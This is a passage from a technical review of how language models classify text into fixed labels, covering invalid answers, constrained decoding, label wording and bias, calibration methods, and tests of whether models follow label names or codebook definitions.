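Analysts must decide how to treat answers that match no label, and the choice can reverse a result. Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy from compliant answers only. On this measure, definitions raised PaLM 2's accuracy on the headlines from 62.05% to 76.32%. But when given definitions, PaLM 2 complied so rarely that the higher figure is based on about 76 of some 10,400 answers. If every non-compliant answer counts as wrong, definitions lower accuracy from about 25% to 0.6%.

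Chun and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong and mapped off-list emotions to the nearest of the eight permitted ones. Other rules would have given different scores:

| Treatment of invalid answers | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable counted as wrong, off-list mapped (as published) | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Unreadable discarded, off-list mapped | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Unreadable and off-list both counted as wrong | 11.0% to 18.7% | 24.3% to 25.0% |

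The bottom row has ranges because the totals do not show how many of the mapped answers were correct. Llama, which had no unreadable answers, leads by more than six points in the published results but falls slightly behind GPT-5-mini if the unreadable answers are discarded. (With only 300 scenarios, a gap of one point means nothing.)

Discarding unreadable answers can inflate a model's score if the model fails to answer mostly on hard cases. There is some evidence that this did not happen here. When the prompt asked GPT-5-mini to reason in steps, it produced no unreadable answers and scored 24.3%, close to the 25.8% above. The reasoning may also have improved its answers, but it barely changed the average across the seven models. Chun and colleagues' conclusion that the task is hard holds either way, but their scores partly measure whether a model can write JSON.

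Cook and Song use both rules in one study. They normally count an unreadable answer as wrong, but when they draw ten answers to estimate a model's confidence, they remove the unreadable ones first. If five answers are "billing", three are another label and two are unreadable, the confidence in "billing" is 5/8, or 62.5%, instead of 50%.

Asking again works only if the model draws its answers at random, because with greedy decoding it should repeat the same invalid answer. With random draws, the accepted answers keep the relative odds the model originally gave them. If "billing" was nine times as likely as "legal advice", it will still be nine times as likely among the accepted answers. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this property as its reference. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model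 answers from the list. At PaLM 2's lowest rate, 0.73%, it would take more than a hundred attempts per headline on average. A retry that adds a reprimand or repeats the list changes the prompt, so the original odds may not hold.

The last option is remapping, which replaces an invalid label with a valid one. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, do this in a system that labels personal data in web traffic. An embedding model, φ, turns the invalid label l and every valid label l′ into vectors, and the program picks the valid label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

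correct(l) = the label l′ with the highest cos(φ(l), φ(l′))

If the best match falls below a set threshold, the program discards the answer or asks again. The rule is meant for small slips, such as "Date of Birth" for "Date of birth". Cory and Küpper compared versions of their system with and without several other components but did not test this rule separately. Kasliwal and Singh use a similar rule for eBay's frequent off-list topics.

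Remapping is based only on the label, not the text, which makes it risky for anything beyond a slip. Chun and colleagues, who used a fixed table instead of embeddings, changed every "sarcasm" to "disgust". In one of their scenarios, a programmer accidentally undoes most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All the annotators chose sadness. If a model answered "sarcasm" here, it would be describing the remark correctly, but the table would change its answer to the wrong emotion.

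### Constrained decoding step by step

Constrained decoding avoids these choices by blocking every token that could not lead to a permitted label. At each step it then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which can change the label the model chooses.

Suppose the permitted labels are "legal advice" and "billing", and each word is one token. Without restrictions, the model would answer "legal dispute" with probability 0.50, "billing" with 0.45 and "legal advice" with 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) Constrained decoding then works as follows:

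1. The model chooses its first token. "Legal" has probability 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, and "billing" has 0.45. Both can begin a permitted label, so the decoder blocks nothing.
2. If the model chose "billing", the answer is complete. If it chose "legal", the next token would normally be "dispute" with probability 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.91 or "advice" with 0.09.
3. "Legal dispute" is not on the list, so the decoder blocks "dispute". "Advice" is the only token left, and its probability rises to 1.

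The final probability of "legal advice" is therefore 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. Asking again until the model gave a permitted answer would produce a very different result:

| Answer | Unrestricted | Asking again until valid | Blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal dispute | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| legal advice | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| billing | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The decoder picks "legal" because "legal dispute" is a likely answer, and "legal dispute" is ruled out only afterwards. Greedy decoding has the same problem, since "legal" has the highest probability at the first step.

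Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step towards a label y, then

probability of y with blocking = P(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × …)

For "legal advice", m₁ is 1 and m₂ is about 0.09, so its probability becomes 0.05/0.09 ≈ 0.55. For "billing", the only divisor is 1, so its probability stays at 0.45. Asking again divides both labels' probabilities by 0.50, the total probability of the answers on the list. Blocking distorts the choice when the divisors differ between labels, and it most favors labels that begin like a popular answer that is not on the list.

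Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that this distortion can become large when much of the probability lies outside the list. The theorem shows only that, for any given amount of outside probability, some model and list are badly affected, although they call the bias universal.

None of the formula's divisors can exceed 1, so blocking never lowers a label's probability. The wrong labels therefore cannot gain more than the probability the model had put outside the list. In the example, they gain 0.45 and the limit is 0.50. If the model had put 0.98 on the list, they could gain at most 0.02. With lettered options, as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the probability is on the list, so blocking can do little harm.

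That reassurance fails if the model would otherwise begin its answer with "The answer is" or "Okay". Almost all the probability at the first step is then on forbidden tokens, even if the model would have gone on to name a permitted label.

"Distortion" here means a departure from the odds the model gave to the permitted labels. Those odds are not always the best guide to the right answer. If the customer has a legal dispute, "legal advice" may well be the correct queue, and remapping "legal dispute" to it would give the same 0.55 as blocking. This is an example of surface form competition, but blocking corrects it here only because the two phrases share their first word. Blocking would force a model about to write "card found again" towards "card lost" in the same way.

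### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

With a short list, the simplest remedy is to score every label in full. The program multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens and divides the result by the total for all labels, which gives "billing" 0.90. Cook and Song arrange the labels in a tree, where labels that start with the same tokens share a branch, so the model processes those tokens only once. They tested several scoring rules on 11 models and five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels.

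Some of their rules do not remove the distortion. One scores only the tokens where the tree branches, because the other tokens are forced. In the example, it scores "legal" against "billing" and skips "advice", so "legal advice" again gets 0.55. Another rule averages the log probabilities over a label's tokens to avoid penalising long labels, which gives "billing" about 0.67.

The choice of rule made little difference to accuracy, and the effect was rarely statistically significant. Scoring only the branching tokens cut the number of decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the three longest lists. The prompts contained the permitted labels, so the models probably put little probability on anything else. The full product is safer when a model might put more probability on other answers.

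Averaging over tokens can also skew the ranking of labels. Wang and colleagues scored their gesture labels this way, and one model, MiMo-VL, ranked "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie" first for nearly every clip. Its accuracy, averaged over the gesture classes, was 3.25%, compared with 24.45% when it wrote its answers. The label's length may be part of the reason, because the later words of a long phrase are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which improves the label's average score.

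With another model, InternVL3.5, correcting for each label's score on a blank video raised accuracy from 3.29% to 17.68%, still below the 20.34% it achieved by writing its answer. So scoring every label guarantees a valid answer, but the label prior can still determine which label is chosen.

Replacing the labels with single-token identifiers removes the shared openings, but in Cook and Song's experiments it lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points on average.

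Scoring every label is impractical when the list has millions of entries, such as the set of about six million Wikipedia page titles that Ye and colleagues used. Their method draws a title with ordinary blocking and accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the divisors m₁, m₂ and so on. In the two-label example, the method would always accept "billing" but accept "legal advice" only 9% of the time, which restores the odds of 0.90 to 0.10. If it rejects every draw up to a set limit, it makes a final weighted choice from a new batch.

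With a limit of four draws, the average score for matching names to Wikipedia pages rose from 0.768 to 0.800 for one model and from 0.776 to 0.789 for another. These gains are modest, and the lists were far too long to fit in a prompt.

Dang and colleagues track several partial answers at once and use a smaller model to estimate which of them can still lead to a likely valid answer. On a test of database queries, the method raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight partial answers, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. They did not test it on lists of labels.

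Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unconstrained draft, then put that draft in the prompt and apply the constraint. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.24% to 39.0%. Much of that gain may come from letting the model work out the answer before committing to it, which matters less when sorting a short message.

### A formatting fault or a gap in the list

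A model may answer outside the list because it failed to copy a label or because the list lacks a category the texts need. "Touchng jaw" is plainly a copying fault, but "shipping-issue" could have either cause. The eBay models may have received complaints that none of the 112 topics covered, or they may have combined familiar words into a name that sounded right. Kasliwal and Singh judged most of the invented topics plausible, but someone would have to read the messages to check whether an existing topic would have fit.

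If a model gives the same new label to many similar texts, the list probably has a gap or two of its labels are hard to tell apart. But if the model keeps answering "sarcasm" when asked for an emotion, it may have misinterpreted the question, because sarcasm is a manner of speaking. A clearer instruction would help in that case, and adding "sarcasm" to the list would make the list worse.

A low rate of out-of-list answers is poor evidence that a list is complete, since GPT-4 hardly ever indicated that none of the options fit when Xu and colleagues removed the correct banking intent. Constrained decoding removes even this weak signal, and so does remapping if the program keeps only the repaired label. The bank can preserve the signal by storing the model's original wording, or by running a small sample of messages without constraints and reading the answers that fall outside the list.

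## How the wording of the labels changes the answer

The wording of labels strongly affects how models classify text, even when the categories stay the same. Experimenters test this by keeping the rest of the prompt fixed and replacing labels with synonyms, such as "missing card" for "card lost" when sorting messages into queues. Wording matters partly because some names describe a category better than others, and partly because models are biased towards certain words regardless of the text.

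### Synonyms for agreeing and disagreeing

Stance classification, which asks whether a text supports or opposes a claim, suits this kind of test because researchers already use many names for the same stances, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "support" and "deny". In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) used nine English stance datasets, four with two labels and five with three or four. They gathered synonyms for the labels from the datasets, the lexical database WordNet and Claude, then removed unsuitable ones by hand, which gave them between 31 and 248 label sets per dataset.

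Three models, Flan-T5-xl, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, classified the same texts with each set of labels in turn. They wrote their answers by greedy decoding, and in more than 95% of cases the answer was one of the listed labels. The gap between the best and worst wording exceeded 0.1 in F1 score for every model and dataset, and exceeded 0.2 in 21 of the 27 combinations. Some of the larger gaps were:

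| Dataset and original labels | Model | Worst | Original | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibmcs (pro, con) | Llama 3 | 0.592 | 0.679 | 0.756 | 0.834 |
| perspectrum (support, undermine) | Llama 3.1 | 0.376 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.909 |
| emergent (for, against, observing) | Llama 3 | 0.387 | 0.467 | 0.547 | 0.740 |
| semeval (favour, against, neither) | Flan-T5-xl | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.539 | 0.706 |
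| rumoureval (support, deny, query, comment) | Flan-T5-xl | 0.281 | 0.381 | 0.520 | 0.761 |

The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of wordings tried, and a single bad set of labels can make it large. On perspectrum, Llama 3.1's average is much closer to its best score than to its worst, so most wordings worked well and a few failed badly. The failures often came from a strong bias toward one label. For example, with "support", "deny" and "neither" on semeval, Flan-T5-xl tended to answer "support" every time.

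Some of the gains probably come from clearer labels. In rumoureval, where the task is to classify social media posts about rumours, the best label set for Flan-T5-xl was "confirm, reject, question, neutral". Almost any reply to a rumour is a comment, so "neutral" is a better name than "comment" for a reply that takes no side. Two-label datasets are a cleaner test because their labels are simple opposites, and their gaps still ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

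Longer labels made little difference on average. Changing "agree" to "agree with the claim", or something even longer, usually moved the score by less than 0.06, although Llama 3 lost more than 0.2 with one good set of labels on rumoureval. Explaining each label in a sentence raised Llama 3's worst score on emergent from 0.388 to 0.560, but lowered Flan-T5-xl's from 0.487 to 0.378.

Li and colleagues also describe the effect of label order as limited on average. That is true of Flan-T5-xl, whose score changed by 0.01 to 0.04, but Llama 3.1's score changed by 0.13 on snopes, which has only two labels. Reordering the best label sets sometimes lowered the score by more than 0.2 and never raised it by as much as 0.1, while some poor sets improved substantially. Part of this pattern comes from how they chose the sets, because a set that ranks among the best in one order probably scored well partly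 because of that order, so a new order is more likely to lower its score than to raise it.

### Choosing labels from neuron activity

Li and colleagues then looked for a way to choose good labels without any gold labels. They examined the neurons (individual computing units) in the model's last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. With some label sets, a few neurons had far more extreme values than the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

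kurtosis = average of (a − μ)⁴ / [average of (a − μ)²]²

Here, a is a neuron's value and μ is the mean over all the neurons. If five neurons have the value 0 and five have the value 10, the kurtosis is 1. If nine have the value 0 and one has the value 10, it is about 8.1.

Label sets with higher kurtosis tended to score lower. On the stance datasets, the rank correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.58 for Llama 3 and from −0.07 to −0.43 for Llama 3.1. These correlations are modest, and Li and colleagues did not alter the neurons to test whether the extreme values cause the errors.

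The selection method, LOADS, runs every candidate label set on 100 unlabelled texts and picks the set with the lowest average kurtosis. The largest gain was on the emergent dataset, where Llama 3's test score rose from 0.342 with the original labels to 0.587. The table gives simple averages of the published test scores on the nine stance datasets and two topic datasets.

| Model | Original labels | Labels chosen by LOADS | Datasets improved |
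|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.526 | 0.609 | 11 of 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.561 | 0.629 | 10 of 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.673 | 0.678 | 6 of 11 |
| Flan-T5-xl 3B | 0.658 | 0.661 | 7 of 11 |
| Flan-T5-xxl 13B | 0.663 | 0.664 | 7 of 11 |

The method clearly helped the two Llama models but on average made almost no difference to the others. The Flan-T5 models did much worse with new labels on AG News, probably because their training had included that dataset with its original labels.

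Even for Llama 3, some of the gain may have come simply from replacing poor labels. On the validation texts, the average candidate set beat the original labels on six of the nine stance datasets, so a random choice of synonyms would often have helped too. Li and colleagues did not compare LOADS with a random choice.

They tested two simpler remedies. One kept the original labels in the prompt and added the probabilities of their synonyms afterwards. This changed little because the models already gave most of their probability to the listed words, leaving little room for surface form competition. The other prompted the model without listing any labels and used the candidate words to which it gave the highest probability. These rarely gave the best result, so the words a model would produce without a list are not necessarily the best ones to list.

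The best labels also depend on the model. LOADS selected "endorse" and "deny" for Llama 3 on all the stance datasets, but often selected other words for other models. A bank that tunes its labels for one model should test them again when it changes models.

### Renaming one label can affect another

Feuer, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ArcheType*, used language models to identify what kind of data a table column contains. In one test, a T5 model sorted columns of chemistry data into 20 categories, first with one set of labels and then with some of them renamed. (The text says they renamed six labels, but their table shows seven different names.) Only three categories changed substantially, and two of those had kept their names:

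| Label before | Label after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemical | concept preferred label | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| patent title | unchanged | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| SMILES (a way of writing molecules as text) | unchanged | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| person's last name | author family name | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The first drop is easy to understand, because "concept preferred label" gives little indication that the category covers chemical names. The other two drops show that a model's accuracy on one category can depend on how the other categories are labelled.

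This can happen in two ways. A model may choose the renamed label more often and the other labels less often. The new name may also change the odds between two labels whose names stayed the same, much as adding an option did in Rajput and colleagues' experiment. Feuer and colleagues' scores don't show which labels the misclassified patent titles received, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

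Label order may also have affected the result. Feuer and colleagues normally listed labels alphabetically, so changing "person's last name" to "author family name" would have moved that label towards the top of the list. When they shuffled the original labels without renaming any, scores changed substantially for seven categories. The renaming test therefore can't show how much of the change came from the new wording.

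Still, it is a good reason to judge labels as a set. If the bank renames "card lost", it should test the whole list again, because checking only the messages about lost cards could miss new errors in "card not working".

### Where label preferences come from

A label prior is a model's preference for a label before it has seen the text. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) divide these preferences into three kinds by source.

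Vanilla-label bias comes from the label's name. A model may be more likely to write "good" than "atrocious". Context-label bias comes from the rest of the prompt, including its template and any solved examples. For instance, models are often biased towards the label of the last example. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts. Medical notes usually concern people with health problems, so ordinary medical words may make a model more likely to answer "sick" even when the patient is healthy.

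To measure domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues compared a model's label probabilities after random English words with its probabilities after random words from the dataset:

bias = ½ × Σ |P(y | English words) − P(y | dataset words)|

The sum runs over all the labels y. In a test on hate speech in tweets, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" after random English words. After random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. If "no preference" means 0.50 for each label, the bias is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. But random words from such tweets may include insults, so "hate" is a somewhat reasonable answer.

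Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, isolated the effect of label names more cleanly. They tested 11 pairs of labels on the same film reviews, changing only the label words, in prompts that contained solved examples but no written list of labels. Half of the 200 reviews were favourable. With eight examples, Qwen3.5-9B-Base gave the favourable label to 48% of them when the labels were "strong" and "weak", and to all of them when the labels were "kind" and "cruel". Even with "positive" and "negative", which are more natural labels for film reviews, the model labelled 88% of the reviews "positive".

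Guo and Yuan found little evidence that vanilla-label bias comes from how common a word is in the training data, although researchers often attribute it to this. In 14 cases, a model gave nearly every text the same label and one of the two label words was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common word in only seven of them. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better guide, and predicted the favoured label in 33 of 45 cases.

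### Measuring label bias across 279 tasks

Accuracy alone does not show how biased a model is, so Reif and Schwartz (2024) used two other measures in *Beyond Performance*, testing ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The prompts contained task instructions and zero to 16 solved examples.

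One measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), shows how unevenly accuracy is spread over the K labels:

RSD = √[(1/K) × Σ (accuracy on label i − overall accuracy)²] / overall accuracy

The other, BiasScore, compares the average probability p̂(y) that the model gives each label with an equal share:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |p̂(y) − 1/K|

Reif and Schwartz first average the probabilities separately for each gold label, so a model does not count as biased just because the dataset has many "yes" texts.

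A model can have a low BiasScore and a high RSD. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 for every text, and half the texts belong to each label. Its BiasScore is 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so its accuracy is 100% on one label and 0% on the other, and its RSD is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

Every Llama 2 model had an RSD of at least 0.6 with two examples or none, and the base models' RSD was around 0.9. Eight examples lowered it to about 0.4, and more examples barely lowered it further. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, which suggests that the tuned models classified more categories correctly but still gave some labels too much probability.

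RSD reflects more than label bias, because a model can also do worse on one label when that label's texts are harder. Reif and Schwartz report that RSD tended to be higher when performance was lower, with a correlation of −0.74, but part of this correlation arises because the formula for RSD divides by accuracy.

Bias was usually lower on 18 tasks where the labels were interchangeable letters or numbers, but it was still considerable, so neutral labels don't guarantee unbiased answers.

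### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which, like domain conditional PMI, divides each label's probability by a baseline. The experimenter gets the baseline by running the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of the text. The placeholder contains no information about the right label, so the method assumes that every label should then be equally likely.

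Suppose that with "N/A" in place of a film review, a model gives "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.30, rescaled to add up to one. The experimenter needs two weights that make these equal:

w(positive) × 0.70 = w(negative) × 0.30

The weights 1/0.70 and 1/0.30 do this, because both sides become 1. If the model then gives a real review 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative", the corrected scores are

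positive: 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86

negative: 0.40 / 0.30 ≈ 1.33

The answer changes from "positive" to "negative", because the review made "positive" less likely than the placeholder did.

With two labels, the method only moves the cut-off. Let p be the probability of "positive" for the review and r its probability for the placeholder. The method chooses "positive" when p/r > (1 − p)/(1 − r), which simplifies to p > r. The cut-off moves from 0.50 to 0.70, but the order of the reviews from most to least positive stays the same. Calibration can therefore help a model that ranks texts well but has a poor cut-off, though not one whose probabilities don't depend on the text.

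The early gains were large. GPT-3's accuracy on AG News rose from 43.9% to 73.9% with no solved examples in the prompt, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.4% with no examples.

But a placeholder can itself be biased. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers towards the positive label on sentiment tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes another problem, on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model favours "entailment", the label for a match, possibly because the two texts are identical.

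### Other reference points

Two later methods keep the same division but estimate the label prior from different inputs. Domain-context calibration, proposed by Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the dataset. It builds 20 random texts of average length and averages the label probabilities. Batch calibration uses the average over the real texts that the model has to classify. In the film example, the choice of method could change the result for the same review (the numbers are invented):

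| Method | Input used to estimate the prior | Prior for "positive" | Label for a review with 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 (the usual cut-off) | Positive |
| Contextual calibration | "N/A" | 0.70 | Negative |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from reviews | 0.55 | Positive |
| Batch calibration | All the reviews in the batch | 0.65 | Negative |

Fei and colleagues compared contextual and domain-context calibration on tweets, which the models had to check for hate, irony and offensive language. These are average F1 scores:

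| Model and prompt | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, eight examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, eight examples and instructions | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

These three datasets were chosen for their high domain-label bias, so the gains are probably larger than usual. Reif and Schwartz's broader test was less favourable. Contextual calibration brought little or no improvement and made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models when it had eight or more examples.

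Reif and Schwartz suggest that instruction-tuned models rarely encounter placeholders or random words in training, so the models' outputs on such inputs may be a poor guide to the prior. Their method instead uses the solved examples already in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, asks the model to classify it, and averages the resulting probabilities to estimate the prior. With eight or 16 examples, this beat both older methods on performance and bias, although considerable bias remained.

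Guo and Yuan compared the methods on 45 cases in which a model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label. Contextual and domain-context calibration each restored a reasonable balance in 16 of them, and batch calibration did so in all 45. But a cut-off at the average will usually leave some texts on each side, so accuracy is a better test. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the corrected probabilities no longer contained any useful information about the text.

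Batch calibration also needs a batch of messages to average over, so a bank that answers each message as it arrives would have to estimate the average from earlier ones. If nearly all the messages really do belong to one category, a high average for that label is partly correct, and dividing by it could turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Long and short labels

The examples so far treat each label as a single token, but "card not working" has several. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long labels, because each extra token can only lower the product. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call the resulting unequal treatment label length bias.

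The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for a label with n tokens is the nth root of their product. But easily predicted words can then give a long label too high a score. After "Business &", for example, "Finance" is almost certain whatever the text is about. The gesture label about buttons and ties may have scored too high for the same reason.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose normalized contextual calibration (NCC), which divides each label's geometric mean by the same figure for inputs without content:

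score(y) = P(y | x)^(1/n) / P(y | no content)^(1/n)

They average the denominator over five such inputs, including "N/A" and an empty string.

In a made-up example, a model must label two articles, one about football and one about a bank merger, as either "Sports" or "Business & Finance". When the prompt contains no article, the model assigns "Sports" a probability of 0.05. It assigns the three tokens of "Business & Finance" probabilities of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.98, which have a geometric mean of about 0.245.

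| Article | Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | NCC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Sports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| | Business & Finance | 0.04, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Bank merger | Sports | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| | Business & Finance | 0.06, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.31 | 1.3 |

The product chooses "Sports" for both articles and the geometric mean chooses "Business & Finance" for both. NCC gets both right.

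Dividing the plain products by their baselines would also work in this example, but it can exaggerate differences between long and short labels. If a real text makes every token of every label twice as likely as a placeholder does, the ratio is 2 for a one-token label and 8 for a three-token label. Taking the root first makes the ratio 2 for both.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the methods on eight datasets. These are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B with five solved examples:

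| Method | AG News (4 labels) | BANKING77 (77 labels) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 83.8 | 37.8 | 54.2 |
| Geometric mean | 85.3 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Product divided by baseline | 84.0 | 0.1 | 15.4 |
| NCC | 78.0 | 59.5 | 63.5 |

Larger models benefited too. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 56.5 with the product to 64.5 with NCC.

But these prompts did not list the permitted labels. Five examples can show at most five of the 77 banking intents, so the model had to judge many labels that were not in the prompt. On AG News and SST-5, where the examples could cover every label, NCC lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the correction is unnecessary when the prompt already makes the set of labels clear. A prompt that lists all 77 intents does this, so the large gain on BANKING77 may not carry over to it.

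### Label probabilities and written answers

All these calibration methods need label probabilities, which can be hard to get from commercial models, and NCC needs them for every token in every label. LOADS needs access to the model's neurons, so users of most commercial models can't run it.

Li and colleagues and Feuer and colleagues both found that wording affects written answers as well as probabilities. Guo and Yuan measured both kinds of answer in 1,502 comparisons. In 88% of them, the share of texts that received the first label of the pair differed by less than 10 percentage points between the two kinds of answer. A label prior measured from probabilities is therefore usually a good guide to what the model will write, at least when it answers with the label straight away. Guo and Yuan did not test models that reason at length first.

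Label length bias depends more on the scoring method. It arises when an experimenter combines token probabilities into a score for the whole label, which a model does not do when it writes its answer. In the example above, greedy decoding would compare only the first tokens, and would correctly choose "Sports" for the football article (0.20 against 0.04) and "Business" for the bank merger (0.06 against 0.04).

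Newer models also prefer particular words in what they write. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between two first names, using 50 versions of the question and listing the names in both orders. When only one name began with a vowel, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and two other models chose it about 75% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 60% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

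Neither name was a right answer, so such a preference may only break ties. In a classification task, it would then matter mainly for texts that fit two labels about equally well.

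## Whether models follow the label's name or its definition

A short name such as "card lost" leaves many cases unclear, so researchers who classify texts often write a codebook, a set of category names with definitions and rules for applying them. A model with the codebook in its prompt may apply those rules, or it may rely on the names' usual meanings. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show which it did, because the name and the definition normally lead to the same category.

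An experimenter can separate them by giving each definition to a different name. Here are two of the bank's categories, with invented definitions:

| Name | Usual definition | Reassigned definition |
|---|---|---|
| card lost | The customer can't find the card | A shop or cash machine rejects the card |
| card not working | A shop or cash machine rejects the card | The customer can't find the card |

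A customer writes, "My card fell out of my pocket on the bus." Under the usual codebook, "card lost" is correct by both name and definition. Under the reassigned codebook, a model that applies the definitions answers "card not working", while a model that relies on the names still answers "card lost".

### Seven tests from political science

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) proposed this swap as one of seven tests for models that work from a codebook. Political scientists particularly need such tests because projects often define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category.

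| Test | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that the model answers with a label from the codebook |
| Recall of definitions | Pastes in a definition word for word and asks for its label |
| Recall of examples | Does the same with the codebook's own examples |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries |
| Exclusion rule | Adds a rule that a category does not apply to texts about an elephant, and adds an elephant to some texts |
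| Generic names | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on |
| Swapped names | Attaches each name to a different definition |

Halterman and Keith ran the tests with a codebook of 12 kinds of political violence in Pakistan. Three of the four open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) did well on the first three tests, so they could find the right entry in a long prompt. All four changed some answers when the order of the entries changed. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, went on to the last three tests. Both did poorly on the exclusion rule and lost accuracy with generic and swapped label names. They could match a definition to its label but often failed to apply it to a new text.

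Some individual errors show Mistral-7B following a label's name over its definition. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. It labelled a report "rally", a word in the report's first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook one after another. The full version worked best, but without the clarifications and examples, Mistral-7B did better with names alone than with names and definitions.

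If accuracy drops when the labels have generic names, the result is hard to interpret, because a good name carries information that a one-sentence definition may lack, and even a careful reader might do worse without it. Swapping the names between definitions is a clearer test, because the answer shows whether the model followed the name or the definition.

### Counting which one wins

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, carried out the swap on a larger scale with Halterman and Keith's three datasets: news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. They gave every definition a new label, repeated this with ten different rearrangements, and had Mistral-7B classify the same 1,000 texts per dataset each time. These are the average results, in per cent:

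| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another valid label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Political violence | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party platforms | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

Answers matched the original label more often than the reassigned definition on every dataset. Picking labels at random would match the reassigned definition about 12.5% of the time with the eight protest labels, 8.3% with the 12 violence labels and 2% with the 49 platform labels. Mistral-7B did barely better than chance, except on the protest reports, where it did slightly worse.

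The reassigned definitions still seem to have changed many of the model's answers, though often not to the label they called for. With only the names in the prompt, the model had a weighted F1 score (an average that gives larger categories more weight) of 0.44 on political violence. If the definitions had no influence, it should have kept the original label about that often after the reassignment, but it did so for only 21% of the texts. This comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures. Two thirds of the answers matched neither the original label nor the new definition.

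The tasks are hard for Mistral-7B even when nothing is reassigned. With the normal codebook, its F1 scores were 0.64 on protest reports, 0.55 on political violence and 0.42 on party platforms. The reassignment results should be compared with those scores rather than with 100%.

A larger model did not clearly do better. On a smaller sample of 200 texts per dataset, with one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B followed the definition for 24.5% of the protest reports and kept the original label for 57.0%. For party platforms, the figures were 0.0% and 49.5%. All four models that Mishra and colleagues tested this way kept the original label more often than they followed the definition, on all three datasets.

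### Neutral names

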